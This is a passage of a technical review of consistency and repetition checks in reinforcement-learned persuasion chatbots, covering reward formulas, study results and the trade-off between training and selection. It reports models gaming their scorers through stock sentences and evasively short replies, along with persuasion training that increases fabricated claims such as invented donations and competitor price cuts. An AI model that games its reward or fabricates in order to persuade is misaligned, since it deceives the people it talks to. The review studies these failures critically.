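This only works if the classifiers label the lines correctly, and they often don't. Their F1 scores were 0.66 for the chatbot's lines and 0.62 for the user's. A wrong label can also cause errors much later in the conversation. If the classifier mistakes "maybe later" for a refusal, the profile will contain the wrong value until another line changes it. Shi and colleagues report that the detector flagged 6.6% of candidates as inconsistent, but not how many of those flags were right or how many contradictions it missed.

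The detector also checks only five attributes, so it can catch the claim about a dollar donated yesterday only if one of them records whether the speaker has donated. Shi and colleagues suggest adding attributes as a conversation goes on, but leave this to future work.

### Catching repeated sentences

The repetition detector uses word overlap. It takes the set of different words in a candidate, A, and the set in an earlier sentence, B, and calculates their Jaccard similarity:

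J = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in A or B or both)

A candidate counts as a possible repetition if J is at least 0.5. Suppose the chatbot has already asked "Would you like to make a donation today?" The candidate "Would you like to make a small donation today?" shares eight of nine words with that question, so J is 0.89. "Could you give a little to Save the Children today?" makes the same request but shares only four of fourteen words with the original question, so J is 0.29 and the detector doesn't flag it.

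Shi and colleagues also tried comparing sentences by meaning, but found that word overlap worked best. Models like ARDM tend to repeat common sentences from their training data almost word for word, so these repetitions are easy to catch.

Some repetitions are necessary, so the detector makes two exceptions. The chatbot can repeat a question that the user hasn't answered, and it can repeat a statement if the user has just asked for that information. The detector uses the profiles to check whether a question already has an answer, so it may misclassify questions about anything outside the five attributes. With these exceptions, it labelled 9.0% of candidates as repetitions.

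### The classifier they set aside

Shi and colleagues also trained a contradiction detector on Dialogue NLI. They describe its performance as "limited" and suggest that the dataset's chats were too different from donation conversations. They give no scores or examples of its mistakes.

Their explanation is plausible given what the dataset covers, but without scores it's impossible to tell whether the classifier missed contradictions, raised too many false alarms, or both. The trial shows only that one classifier from around 2020, used without adaptation, didn't satisfy its developers, which isn't enough to conclude that NLI can't work in persuasion.

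Shi and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling contradictions by hand, which is expensive and has to be redone for each new subject. But the profiles still depend on manual work, because someone has to choose the attributes and the dialogue-act classifiers must be trained on labelled conversations.

### The rewards

Reinforcement learning for dialogue often needs a simulated user to talk to the chatbot. Shi and colleagues thought a realistic persuadee would be as hard to build as the persuader, so they trained on existing conversations between humans. At each of the persuader's turns, the model writes ten candidates and the detectors check them. The conversation then continues with the human persuader's original reply, whatever the model produced.

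They chose the rewards by trying different values and checking the results on held-out data:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| The human persuader's reply | 10 |
| Clean candidate that uses a persuasion strategy | 3 |
| Clean candidate that doesn't | 2 |
| Candidate flagged as repetitive or inconsistent | −2 |

Sentences longer than 50 tokens get a penalty of 3. The human reply gets such a large reward because there is only one for every ten candidates. A dialogue-act classifier also identifies which candidates use a strategy. Since the strategies include self-modeling and personal stories, the bonus for using one probably rewards some fabrications.

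Training normalizes these numbers before using them. Suppose a turn produces five clean candidates with a strategy, three without, and two flagged ones. Together with the human reply, their average reward is about 2.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual way to normalize, gives:

| Reply | Normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Human reply | +2.5 |
| Clean, with a strategy | +0.2 |
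| Clean, without a strategy | −0.2 |
| Flagged | −1.5 |

Training mainly makes the human reply more probable and flagged replies less probable. It also makes a clean reply without a strategy slightly less probable, even though its reward is positive.

The updates use PPO, whose limit on each update works as follows. If r is the reply's new probability divided by its old one, and A is its normalized reward, training tries to increase

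min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Take a flagged reply with A = −1.5, and let ε be 0.2. As the reply becomes less probable, the value rises from −1.5 to −1.2. It reaches −1.2 when the probability has fallen by a fifth, and making the reply even less probable gains nothing more in that update. The objective also includes a KL charge, measured from ARDM.

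Even with both limits, the model kept drifting. Its perplexity on held-out conversations improved at first, was best after seven dialogues and then got worse, so Shi and colleagues stopped training after 35. After the first seven, the model had trained on about 700 of its own candidates. At the final system's flag rates, fewer than 50 of those would have been flagged as inconsistent, whereas Li and colleagues' unlikelihood training used 110,000 contradictions. Shi and colleagues don't state which version they deployed, but developers normally choose the one with the best held-out score.

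### Choosing the reply to send

When PersRFI runs, it again writes ten candidates for each turn. The filter discards any that the repetition or inconsistency detector flags, and 84.4% of candidates pass. If none of the ten passes, the model writes one more sentence and sends it.

All ten candidates failed in 0.2% of cases. If each candidate had an independent 15.6% chance of failing, this would happen about once in 100 million turns, so the failures tend to occur together, as they did with BlenderBot's beam search.

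The imitator then chooses among the candidates that passed. To train it, Shi and colleagues had one human expert hold ten conversations with the model, looking at ten candidates for each turn. They asked the expert to mark every acceptable reply instead of ranking the replies by persuasiveness, because they thought this would be faster and less subjective. The work took three hours and produced 1,077 labelled replies.

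The imitator is a classifier that predicts whether the expert would have accepted a reply. It was right on 79.4% of 216 held-out examples and selected 60.1% of the final system's candidates. It learned from judgments about whether replies were acceptable, although Shi and colleagues describe it as picking the most persuasive ones. It can therefore learn to reject replies for faults that neither detector covers, such as repeating an earlier point in new words, ignoring a question, or making no sense.

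The imitator's training examples also suit the task. Classifiers that judge whether a reply fits a conversation often learn to reject random lines from other conversations, which is easy. The replies the expert rejected came from the same model and the same conversation as the accepted ones, so the imitator had to learn finer differences.

### What users gave, and how they rated it

Shi and colleagues recruited about 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the chatbot. (It can't have been exactly 50 every time, because 57% and 61% of 50 aren't whole numbers.) Nobody could take part twice. Afterwards, users privately entered a donation of up to $2 and rated the conversation from one to five:

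| Version | Non-repetition | Consistency | Persuasiveness | Overall | Mean donation | Gave something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDM | 3.17 | 3.95 | 2.33 | 3.61 | $0.33 | 50% |
| Filter only | 3.25 | 3.84 | 2.73 | 3.75 | $0.38 | 57% |
| Filter and imitator | 3.78** | 3.98 | 2.72 | 4.11* | $0.62** | 72%* |
| Reinforcement learning, filter and imitator | 3.50 | 4.17 | 2.98** | 4.00 | $0.53* | 61% |

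One star marks a difference from ARDM that is significant at the 5% level, and two stars mark significance at the 1% level. Shi and colleagues compared each of their three versions only with ARDM, using one-tailed t-tests, which test for a difference in one direction and so reach significance more easily. They ran 21 tests, one for each version on each of seven measures (the table leaves out fluency). About one test would be significant by chance, but six were, so the improvement over ARDM is probably real.

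None of the significant results concerns consistency. The full system has the highest consistency rating, but its lead over ARDM could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that users noticed fewer contradictions.

Shi and colleagues also point out that the full system raised more than the human persuaders in the original dataset. But those persuaders were crowdworkers, not professional fundraisers, and they talked to different participants in an earlier study. The full system also scored higher than MISSA, an earlier donation chatbot with handwritten filtering rules, on every measure available for both, again without a significance test.

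### Did the reinforcement learning help?

The last two rows of the table compare the filter and imitator with and without reinforcement learning. With it, the ratings for consistency and persuasiveness rose, while non-repetition, overall experience, the mean donation and the share of people giving all fell. Shi and colleagues cite the two ratings that rose to conclude that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the replies. They didn't test any of these differences, but their results give a rough idea of how large the uncertainty is.

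The full system's $0.20 lead over ARDM in donations was significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level. For groups of about 50, this means the standard error of the difference was roughly $0.08 to $0.12. The gap between the versions with and without reinforcement learning was $0.09, or about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in the share of people who donated could also easily be due to chance. The version without reinforcement learning was ahead by 11 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 points behind to 29 points ahead.

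The ratings are just as uncertain. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022), a follow-up that added factual answers and social conversation to a persuasive chatbot, reports standard deviations of about 1.1 for persuasiveness ratings. If ratings of PersRFI varied as much, the difference between two groups of 50 would have a standard error of 0.22. The gaps are 0.19 for consistency, 0.26 for persuasiveness and 0.28 for non-repetition. None is much larger than the standard error, so the experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning made the chatbot better or worse.

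The detectors' counts don't show an improvement either. The share of clean candidates was 85.3% without reinforcement learning and 84.4% with it, but it should have risen if the penalty had worked as intended. The chance that a turn had no clean candidate fell from 0.4% to 0.2%, but over 500 turns, roughly the number in 50 conversations, that's a change from two turns to one.

Training also made candidates about one token longer, raised the share that used a persuasion strategy from 49.6% to 51.2%, and lowered perplexity from 12.45 to 12.38.

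The penalty may have had so little effect because the training was very short and because longer replies give a model more chances to repeat or contradict something. Another possible reason is that every earlier line in the training dialogues came from a human, as in Shea and Yu's dataset, so the model got no practice at staying consistent with its own lines.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of penalizing flagged replies, because the same reinforcement learning rewarded human replies and persuasion strategies and penalized long sentences. It didn't test reinforcement learning without the filter, where a penalty would have had the best chance of showing an effect. With the filter in place, users rarely received a flagged reply whether or not the model had learned to avoid them.

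### Did the filter help?

The filter alone changed little. Compared with ARDM, the mean donation was $0.05 higher, the non-repetition rating was 0.08 higher and the consistency rating was 0.11 lower, but none of these differences was significant. Shi and colleagues suggest that the filter alone didn't help because the system still chose at random among the remaining candidates, so its replies weren't persuasive.

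That may explain the donations, but it doesn't explain the ratings for repetition and consistency, which the filter was supposed to improve directly. About 15% of ARDM's candidates fail the checks, so in a conversation with ten replies, the filter should replace one or two. Perhaps many of the rejected replies were fine, or their replacements had faults the detectors couldn't catch. One or two bad replies may also have little effect on a rating of the whole conversation.

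Users may not have meant the same thing by "consistency" as the researchers did. In one transcript, a single mother refuses to donate, and the chatbot keeps trying. She eventually writes, "Well because you are so consistent, I will donate $0.50". She seems to mean that it was persistent. If other users read the word this way, the consistency rating partly measures persistence, which a contradiction detector doesn't affect.

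The other ratings need similar caution. One user gave a chatbot five out of five for persuasiveness and donated nothing. Some users praised a chatbot for not being pushy, while others thought it should have pushed harder.

Adding the imitator to the filter coincided with much larger changes. The mean donation rose from $0.38 to $0.62, a difference of two to three standard errors by the estimate above, and the non-repetition rating rose from 3.25 to 3.78. Shi and colleagues didn't test this comparison statistically, but it's the best evidence in the experiment that any single component helped. They didn't try the imitator without the filter, so the filter might have contributed little even here.

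Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with more people and real donations. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* uses the same donation task, but with simulated persuadees and a language model that judges whether they intend to donate.

### When the imitator supplied the reward

Before settling on the final system's rewards, Shi and colleagues had used the imitator in training as well, rewarding the model for any candidate the imitator selected. This should have taught the model to write acceptable replies directly, but the model learned to produce the same common sentences all the time.

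Shi and colleagues give two reasons. The imitator was wrong about a fifth of the time, and it tended to favour common sentences. Suppose it accepts "They do great work for children" nine times out of ten, whatever the woman has just said, but a specific answer to her question only seven times out of ten. The stock sentence gets a higher reward on average, so each update makes it more probable. The model then writes it more often, which leads to more updates in the same direction.

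The repetition detector should have prevented this, but the training setup probably kept it from doing so. If the failed trial used the same procedure as the final training, the conversation continued with the human reply after every turn, so the model's own stock sentence never entered the history. The model could repeat that sentence at every turn, and the detector would have no earlier copy to compare it with.

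The imitator didn't cause this problem when it only chose among finished candidates. It had the same error rate and presumably the same bias toward common sentences, but its choices didn't change the model, so the ten candidates stayed as varied as before. The filter also worked properly in live conversations, because once the chatbot had sent a stock sentence, that sentence was in the history and the filter could remove the next copy before the imitator made its choice.

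## What do other persuasion systems reward when they reward consistency?

Other persuasion systems rarely reward the absence of contradictions. PersRFI compares a candidate reply with stored facts about each speaker. Two later donation chatbots were instead rewarded for replies that resembled a human's, and this reward was called consistency or coherence. A travel company's price negotiator learns from checks against business rules. Three newer systems learn mainly from changes in the persuadee's attitude or decision, without checking whether the persuader contradicts itself. No published persuasion system seems to use an NLI classifier's output as a training reward.

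### Similarity to a human reply

Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, started from ARDM, as PersRFI did, and trained it to show more empathy. They used PPO on the PersuasionForGood conversations. At each turn, the model writes two candidates, and each gets the reward

R = 0.1 · repetition + 0.1 · consistency + 0.55 · emotion + 0.25 · persuasion

The emotion and persuasion terms are high when classifiers give the candidate the same labels as the human persuader's actual reply. The consistency term also compares the candidate with that reply. It is the METEOR score, which researchers developed to grade machine translations by matching their words, including synonyms, to a reference translation. The original formula is

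METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) · (1 − 0.5 · (c/m)³)

where P is the share of the candidate's words that match the reference, R is the share of the reference's words that match the candidate, m is the number of matches, and c is the number of unbroken runs they form.

Suppose a human persuader in the training data has said that they've never given to the charity, and their next line is "I have not donated to them before". Two candidates score very differently:

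- "I have donated to them before" matches six of the seven words in two runs, so it scores 0.85.
- "This would be my first gift" matches none of them, so it scores 0.

The first candidate contradicts the persuader's earlier statement and the second agrees with it. METEOR can't detect this difference because it compares each candidate only with the human reply, not with the earlier conversation. Rewarding similarity may still encourage consistency indirectly if the human replies are mostly consistent, but ARDM had already learned to imitate those replies in its ordinary training.

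The consistency term also has very little influence, since it can change the total reward by at most 0.1, while the emotion term can change it by 1.65. As in PersRFI, the human reply gets a reward of 10, so normalization shrinks the differences between the candidates further. If the three rewards at one turn are 10, 0.5 and 0.4, their standard deviation is 4.5, and the gap between the two candidates shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02.

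Many of the same researchers then built a polite version, *PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, 2022), and trained it with five rewards. Persuasion and emotion each have a weight of 0.3, politeness 0.2, and METEOR and repetition 0.1 each. Here they call the METEOR score "dialogue coherence" and use "consistency" for the politeness reward, which is high when the candidate uses the same politeness strategy as the human reply. A friendly contradiction could earn this reward if the human reply was friendly too.

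At inference time, PEPDS also uses another model to rewrite replies that a classifier labels unempathetic. Mishra and colleagues don't describe checking the rewritten replies for contradictions.

### A repetition penalty that adds points

Both systems measure repetition with the Jaccard similarity between the candidate reply and the persuader's previous turn. Both teams describe this as a penalty, but their printed formulas add it to the reward with a positive weight, which would give a more repetitive reply a higher reward.

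This may be a misprint, and the appendices don't resolve it. Another formula for PEPDS can't be right either, because its persuasion, emotion and politeness terms subtract the candidate's probabilities for every possible label. Those probabilities always sum to 1, so every candidate would get the same score. The code may therefore differ from both formulas.

In one of Samad and colleagues' transcripts, the chatbot describes Save the Children as an international organization that promotes children's rights. When the user asks where it is located, the chatbot repeats the description word for word. The similarity is 1, so the printed formula would add the full 0.1 for this reply. Even with the sign corrected, the term would not penalize a sentence that the chatbot repeats two turns later, because the term compares only replies one turn apart.

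In the same transcript, the chatbot probably contradicts itself. It promises half of its earnings, then says it plans to donate two dollars, usually the whole payment in this version of the task. The user rated the conversation four out of five for consistency and three for non-repetition.

### What the ratings can show

Both teams report better human ratings than PersRFI's:

| System | Consistency | Non-repetition | Persuasiveness | Donated |
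|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDM | 3.95 | 3.17 | 2.33 | 50% |
| PersRFI | 4.17 | 3.50 | 2.98 | 61% |
| Samad and colleagues | 4.59 | 3.89 | 3.91 | 68% |
| PEPDS without rewriting | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.39 | 64% |
| PEPDS | 4.56 | 3.78 | 3.77 | 67% |

The first two rows match the figures that Shi and colleagues had published, so both teams probably copied them instead of rerunning the older chatbots. The raters also differed. Shi and colleagues used about 50 crowdworkers per system, and Samad and colleagues had 20 users. For PEPDS, three employees of the research group rated 40 dialogues. Differences between the raters could explain much of the improvement.

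The donation figures may not be comparable either. Shi and colleagues counted private donations, while both later teams describe their figures as the share of users who agreed to donate, which may include users who didn't keep their promise.

Neither team tested its system without the consistency and repetition terms. They chose the weights by perplexity, and every combination they list gives each of these two terms a weight of at least 0.1. Samad and colleagues write that perplexity rises when both weights are zero, but their table doesn't include that case. The perplexities in the table range only from 11.25 to 11.32, and perplexity doesn't measure contradictions.

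Like PersRFI with its invented daughter, PEPDS received five out of five for consistency in a conversation where it made things up. It told a doubtful user that Save the Children was legitimate because it had worked with the charity for two years, and added that the charity was based in Nairobi. The two years of work are certainly invented, and Save the Children's international headquarters are in London.

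### Checking a price negotiator against its instructions

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained an agent for the Chinese travel company Fliggy. The agent phones hotel managers and tries to persuade them to lower their room prices. As in the donation task, the persuadee has to give something up. The agent also has to handle several numbers correctly, since each room has a selling price that guests pay and a lower take-home price that the hotel receives.

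Their method, REPO, combines three scorers. A preference model, trained on 6,632 examples, scores how well a reply matches what human experts prefer. An LLM judge deducts points for breaking a list of rules, and pattern-matching code catches simpler faults. The total reward is

R = M · (1 ± E/100)

where M is the preference score and E is the sum of the other two scores, limited to between −100 and 100. The sign is plus when M is positive and minus when M is negative, so a deduction always lowers the reward. If the judge deducts 30 points, a preference score of 2 becomes 1.4 and a score of −2 becomes −2.6.

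Zeng and colleagues designed the formula this way to keep training stable and to keep the preference model as the main influence on the reward. As a result, even the largest deduction can only reduce a positive score to zero. Training can still make a reply reduced to zero less probable if the baseline is above zero. But if the preference score is exactly zero, the judge and the rules have no effect.

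The judge's published instructions cover some conflicts that a pairwise contradiction detector would miss. The judge deducts 30 points if the agent treats the manager's silence as agreement, and 30 if it keeps negotiating after the manager has said yes. These mistakes resemble thanking the woman for a donation she has refused to make. The judge also deducts 20 points each for accepting a price above the limit and for offering a service outside the agent's job, such as contacting a colleague.

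The judge makes no separate deduction when the agent contradicts its own earlier statements. It scores the earlier turns first and returns zero if any of them broke a rule, so one early mistake can exempt every later reply from the judge's deductions.

Zeng and colleagues say in their overview that the pattern-matching rules check numbers and prevent excessive promises. But in their more detailed list, the preference model and the judge check price figures, and only the judge checks for out-of-scope offers. The rules mostly catch malformed output, mixed languages, repeated phrases and internal terms such as "work-order".

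Under its instructions, the agent must not make things up and knows only the target and current prices. Yet in one reply, which Zeng and colleagues present as better than the human-written answer, it tells an e-sports hotel that several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered their prices. Nothing in the published conversation supports this claim. The preference data may have encouraged it. In one training example, the preferred reply includes a claim that nearby hotels are lowering prices, while the rejected reply only contains a question about whether 152 yuan would be acceptable. The judge's published list of deductions has none for invented claims about competitors.

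### Results from 9,653 calls

Three experts rated REPO's replies in 30 real conversations at 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, and 3.43 for the untrained model. They also examined 45 conversations in which an earlier model had made mistakes. REPO fixed 34 of these without introducing another problem, GRPO fixed 20, and PPO fixed 15.

Zeng and colleagues didn't remove the judge and the rules separately, so these results can't show what each contributed. The closest comparison is with PPO, which apparently used only the preference model. If so, it suggests that adding the judge and the rules together helps, but it doesn't show which faults they prevent.

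The company then compared REPO with its existing system on 9,653 real customer conversations:

| Measure | Existing system | REPO |
|---|---|---|
| Manager responded after the first line | 46.72% | 58.86% |
| Price request succeeded | 19.32% | 25.26% |

Both differences are statistically significant and are much stronger evidence of persuasion than ratings from a few dozen users. But the existing system worked by recognizing the manager's intent and wasn't a language model trained with different rewards. So the test shows that the new system worked better as a whole, but not whether its consistency checks helped. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often either system gave a wrong price or made a false promise.

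Much of the gain may also have come from the opening line. Dividing the success rate by the response rate gives 41% for the old system and 43% for REPO. The comparison is rough because one call can include several price requests, but it suggests that REPO succeeded more often largely because more managers stayed on the call.

### Rewarding a change in attitude

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) trained small language models to persuade another language model of a claim. The persuader's prompt includes objections the persuadee might have and estimates of how strongly the persuadee holds them. The main reward is the change in the persuadee's attitude after each turn.

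Consistency matters here only in measuring that attitude. Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han and colleagues ask the persuadee about both and calculate

S = 0.5 + (a − b)/8

where a is its agreement with the claim and b its agreement with the opposite, each from 0 to 4. A persuadee that fully agrees with both gets a neutral score of 0.5.

The reward has no term for truth or for contradictions by the persuader. The prompt forbids unverified information, but nothing checks whether the model follows that instruction. The reward does include small terms for format, length and repetition. The repetition penalty applies when more than 10% of the eight-token sequences in an argument also appear in earlier turns. Repeating an entire argument lowers the reward by 0.09. If the persuadee starts at 0.25 and moves one step on one of the two questions, the persuader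 gains 0.17, so repeating an argument can still increase the total reward if it persuades.

The penalty alone didn't prevent repetition. Without the information about the persuadee, overlap between consecutive turns rose to as much as 12% late in training. Adding that information kept the arguments varied under the same penalty. The better-informed persuader also shifted attitudes by 10.64 percentage points more in conversations extended to ten turns. Giving the model something new to argue about seems to have worked better than the penalty, at least with simulated persuadees.

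The system that Zeng et al. built at the Japanese telecoms company KDDI penalizes only the persuadee's changes of mind. Its reward gives a weight of 0.4 to agreement, 0.4 to the donation and 0.2 to the penalty. The penalty is meant to discourage strategies that lead people to agree and then back out. But when Zeng et al. describe their data, they also count people as changing their minds if they donate without having agreed in the conversation. If the penalty uses the same definition, it could discourage a strategy that wins someone over late.

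The rewards are uncertain because small models predict them from the dialogue. The change-of-mind predictor explains only about 6% of the variation in the real outcomes, and the agreement predictor about 1%. Zeng et al. found fewer changes of mind with the penalty, but they measured this with predicted rewards in simulated conversations.

When the KDDI system runs, it usually picks a line that a human persuader wrote in PersuasionForGood. It ranks the lines by

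0.8 · relevance − 0.2 · similarity to lines already selected

A line with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.53. A less relevant but also less similar line, with 0.8 and 0.3, scores 0.58 and ranks higher. This encourages variety, but the scoring doesn't compare the facts in the lines. One line might come from a persuader who had donated and the next from one who never had. Using both would make the chatbot contradict itself, even if each line was true for the person who wrote it.

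The simulated persuadee can be inconsistent as well. In the example dialogue, it agrees to donate, and the chatbot asks how much. The persuadee then asks whether $2 would feel comfortable and explains how many children that could feed. The system labels this line as an offer to donate and responds, "That is great!", even though the persuadee has switched to the persuader's role.

### Reading the persuadee's reaction

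*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced PROBE-RPO, which uses the simulated persuadee's own predictions as a reward. After each turn, the system asks the persuadee three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The persuadee's belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions. The persuader's reward for the turn is half the change in this score, so a rise from −0.8 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.5. This reward has a weight of 0.5 in the total reward.

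The persuader receives 3 points if the final decision is acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. An LLM judge adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy, based on whether the persuader asked about concerns, addressed them and changed its approach after resistance. None of these rewards depends on whether the persuader tells the truth or contradicts itself.

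The reward penalizes repetition indirectly. The persuadee is instructed to end the conversation if the persuader's last two turns add nothing new, which normally leads to the −1 for no decision. Unlike a word-overlap penalty, this rule can catch an old argument restated in new words, if the persuadee recognizes it.

PROBE-RPO won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a version without the belief reward and 5.0% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues haven't tested it with people and leave ethical constraints to future work.

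The simulation may reward fabrication. The persuadee is instructed that vague promises don't resolve a concern, but that sound reasoning or "concrete evidence already at hand" can. It can't look up figures or precedents, so an invented statistic could resolve a concern as well as a real one.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows that training models only to persuade can increase fabrication. The experiment trained two small language models to change a simulated persuadee's beliefs. With a stubborn persuadee, the smaller model's average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also fabricated more in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which they hadn't trained on. ToMAP and PROBE-RPO have different rewards and tasks, so they may not fabricate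 as often, but neither has a reward term that directly discourages fabrication.

### The checks compared

The table leaves out rewards for persuasion itself, such as donations and changes in attitude.

| System | What it checks | Against what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersRFI | Contradictions and repetition | Five facts about each speaker; earlier sentences | Training and run time |
| Samad and colleagues | Word similarity, called consistency; repetition | Human reply; previous turn | Training |
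| PEPDS | Word similarity, called coherence; politeness strategy; repetition | Human reply; previous turn | Training |
| REPO | Prices, assumed agreement and out-of-scope offers; repeated phrases | Instructions and the manager's replies; earlier lines | Training |
| ToMAP | Repetition | Earlier turns | Training |
| KDDI system | Persuadee's changes of mind | Persuadee's agreement and donation | Training |
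| KDDI system | Similar replies | Lines already selected | Run time |
| PROBE-RPO | Lack of new arguments, through the simulated persuadee | Conversation so far | Training |

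## Is it better to train against a detector or to select with it?

For a persuasion system, selection (filtering or reranking) is the safer place to start because it leaves the model unchanged and developers can fix the detector's mistakes as they find them. The closest direct comparison favours training, but it comes from open-domain chat, where the chatbot isn't rewarded for persuading anyone. When a system also rewards persuasion, both training and selection can make contradictions more common, because they favour contradictions that the detector misses.

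### The closest direct comparison

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, compared ways to stop a small version of BlenderBot from contradicting itself. The chatbots replied to conversations from DECODE, and a classifier judged the replies:

| Method | How it works | Judged non-contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | No detector | 79.3% |
| Reranker | Chooses among finished replies | 87.0% |
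| Unlikelihood | Trains on labelled contradictions | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | Trains on labelled contradictions | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated | Also trains on the chatbot's own labelled replies | 96.5% |

Unlikelihood training, described earlier, only makes contradictory tokens less probable. CRINGE compares each one with an alternative. It takes the five other tokens that the model scores highest at that position and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. The loss is

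L = log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁻ is the model's score for the contradictory token and s⁺ is its score for the alternative.

Suppose the donation chatbot has said it hasn't given anything, and the labelled contradiction is "I gave them a dollar yesterday". At the second word, the model might score "gave" at 2 and the alternative "haven't" at 1, which gives a loss of 1.31. If training changes the scores to 0 and 2, the loss falls to 0.13. The model also gets ordinary training on good replies.

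The detector comes in when Adolphs and colleagues repeat the process:

1. They train the model on the labelled replies.
2. The model writes new replies to the training conversations.
3. A classifier labels each new reply as contradictory or not.
4. They add these replies to the training data and train again.

The one-round version uses only human labels, so the classifier's predictions added just 1.2 percentage points. The experiment therefore mostly compares reranking with training on human-labelled contradictions.

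The table also understates the gain from reranking. Adolphs and colleagues took the reranker's score from *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), where the original chatbot scored 77.0%. Reranking therefore gained 10 points, not the 7.7 that the table implies. The reranker also had to choose from beam-search candidates, and might have done better with more varied ones.

No people checked these results. In a parallel test on toxic language, Adolphs and colleagues used the same classifier to label training data and judge the final replies, and they may have done the same for contradictions. People might find a much higher contradiction rate than the classifier's 3.5%, as they did in Nie and colleagues' reranking test.

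Some of the improvement comes from saying less. In one conversation, a speaker says they can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas, and the other person warns them not to overspend. The original chatbot, replying as the first speaker, contradicts itself by claiming not to gamble much. The CRINGE version replies, "That's a good way to look at it!" and asks about the other person's free time. That reply is consistent, but a persuader who answered every difficult question this way wouldn't persuade many people.

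### How far each method can move the replies

If a system generates n candidates and sends the one with the highest score, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. For ten candidates the limit is 1.40, and for 40 it is 2.71.

The formula comes from ranking all possible replies from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, so it usually falls near the top. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The divergence is lower if some replies tie or the model can write only a few different ones.

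Selecting from n candidates also can't make any reply more than n times as likely. If the model writes a false claim once in 1,000 replies, then with ten candidates the selected reply will contain it at most 1 time in 100. Training has no such limit and could make the model write that claim nearly every time, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 6.9 nats.

Sending a random candidate that passes the filter changes the policy even less. If a fraction *a* of candidates pass, the divergence is at most log(1/*a*), which is 0.17 for PersRFI's pass rate of 84.4%.

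Moving further gives a model more chances to exploit a scorer's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model standing in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then used the smaller ones for selection or reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the large model's score:

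- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model and the method. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2, which takes about 150 candidates, and generating more would make the replies worse.

This doesn't show that training is worse for the same benefit. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection to achieve a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two. At equal scores from the smaller model, the two methods' results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

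How far it is worth going also depends on the scorer's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization. More data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments well for both best-of-n selection and direct reweighting of replies.

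These studies used general reward models, not contradiction detectors. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences between replies, without a separate reward model. Training on labelled contradictions, as CRINGE does, may not avoid it either.

### Checkers that models have learned to exploit

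The closest recent test of a contradiction reward comes from factual question answering. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a language model detected no contradiction between its reply and retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward cut the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the model made less than half as many claims as before (13.6 instead of 30.0), but almost as many correct ones (8.6 instead of 8.8).

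The result depended on details of the reward. In one test with a KL weight of 0.001, the model learned to write very short replies, which contain little to contradict. Tripling the weight prevented this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues instead rewarded the share of claims that weren't contradicted, the model added correct but less relevant statements.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they rewarded only the share of claims that web searches supported. That share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a separate language model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession and then listed facts about immigration law. When they also rewarded answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, the preference rate rose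 to 54.4%, and web searches still supported 68.1% of claims.

That improvement may take a lot of training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated the method with a smaller training budget and got about a tenth of the published gains, and the answers were less detailed.

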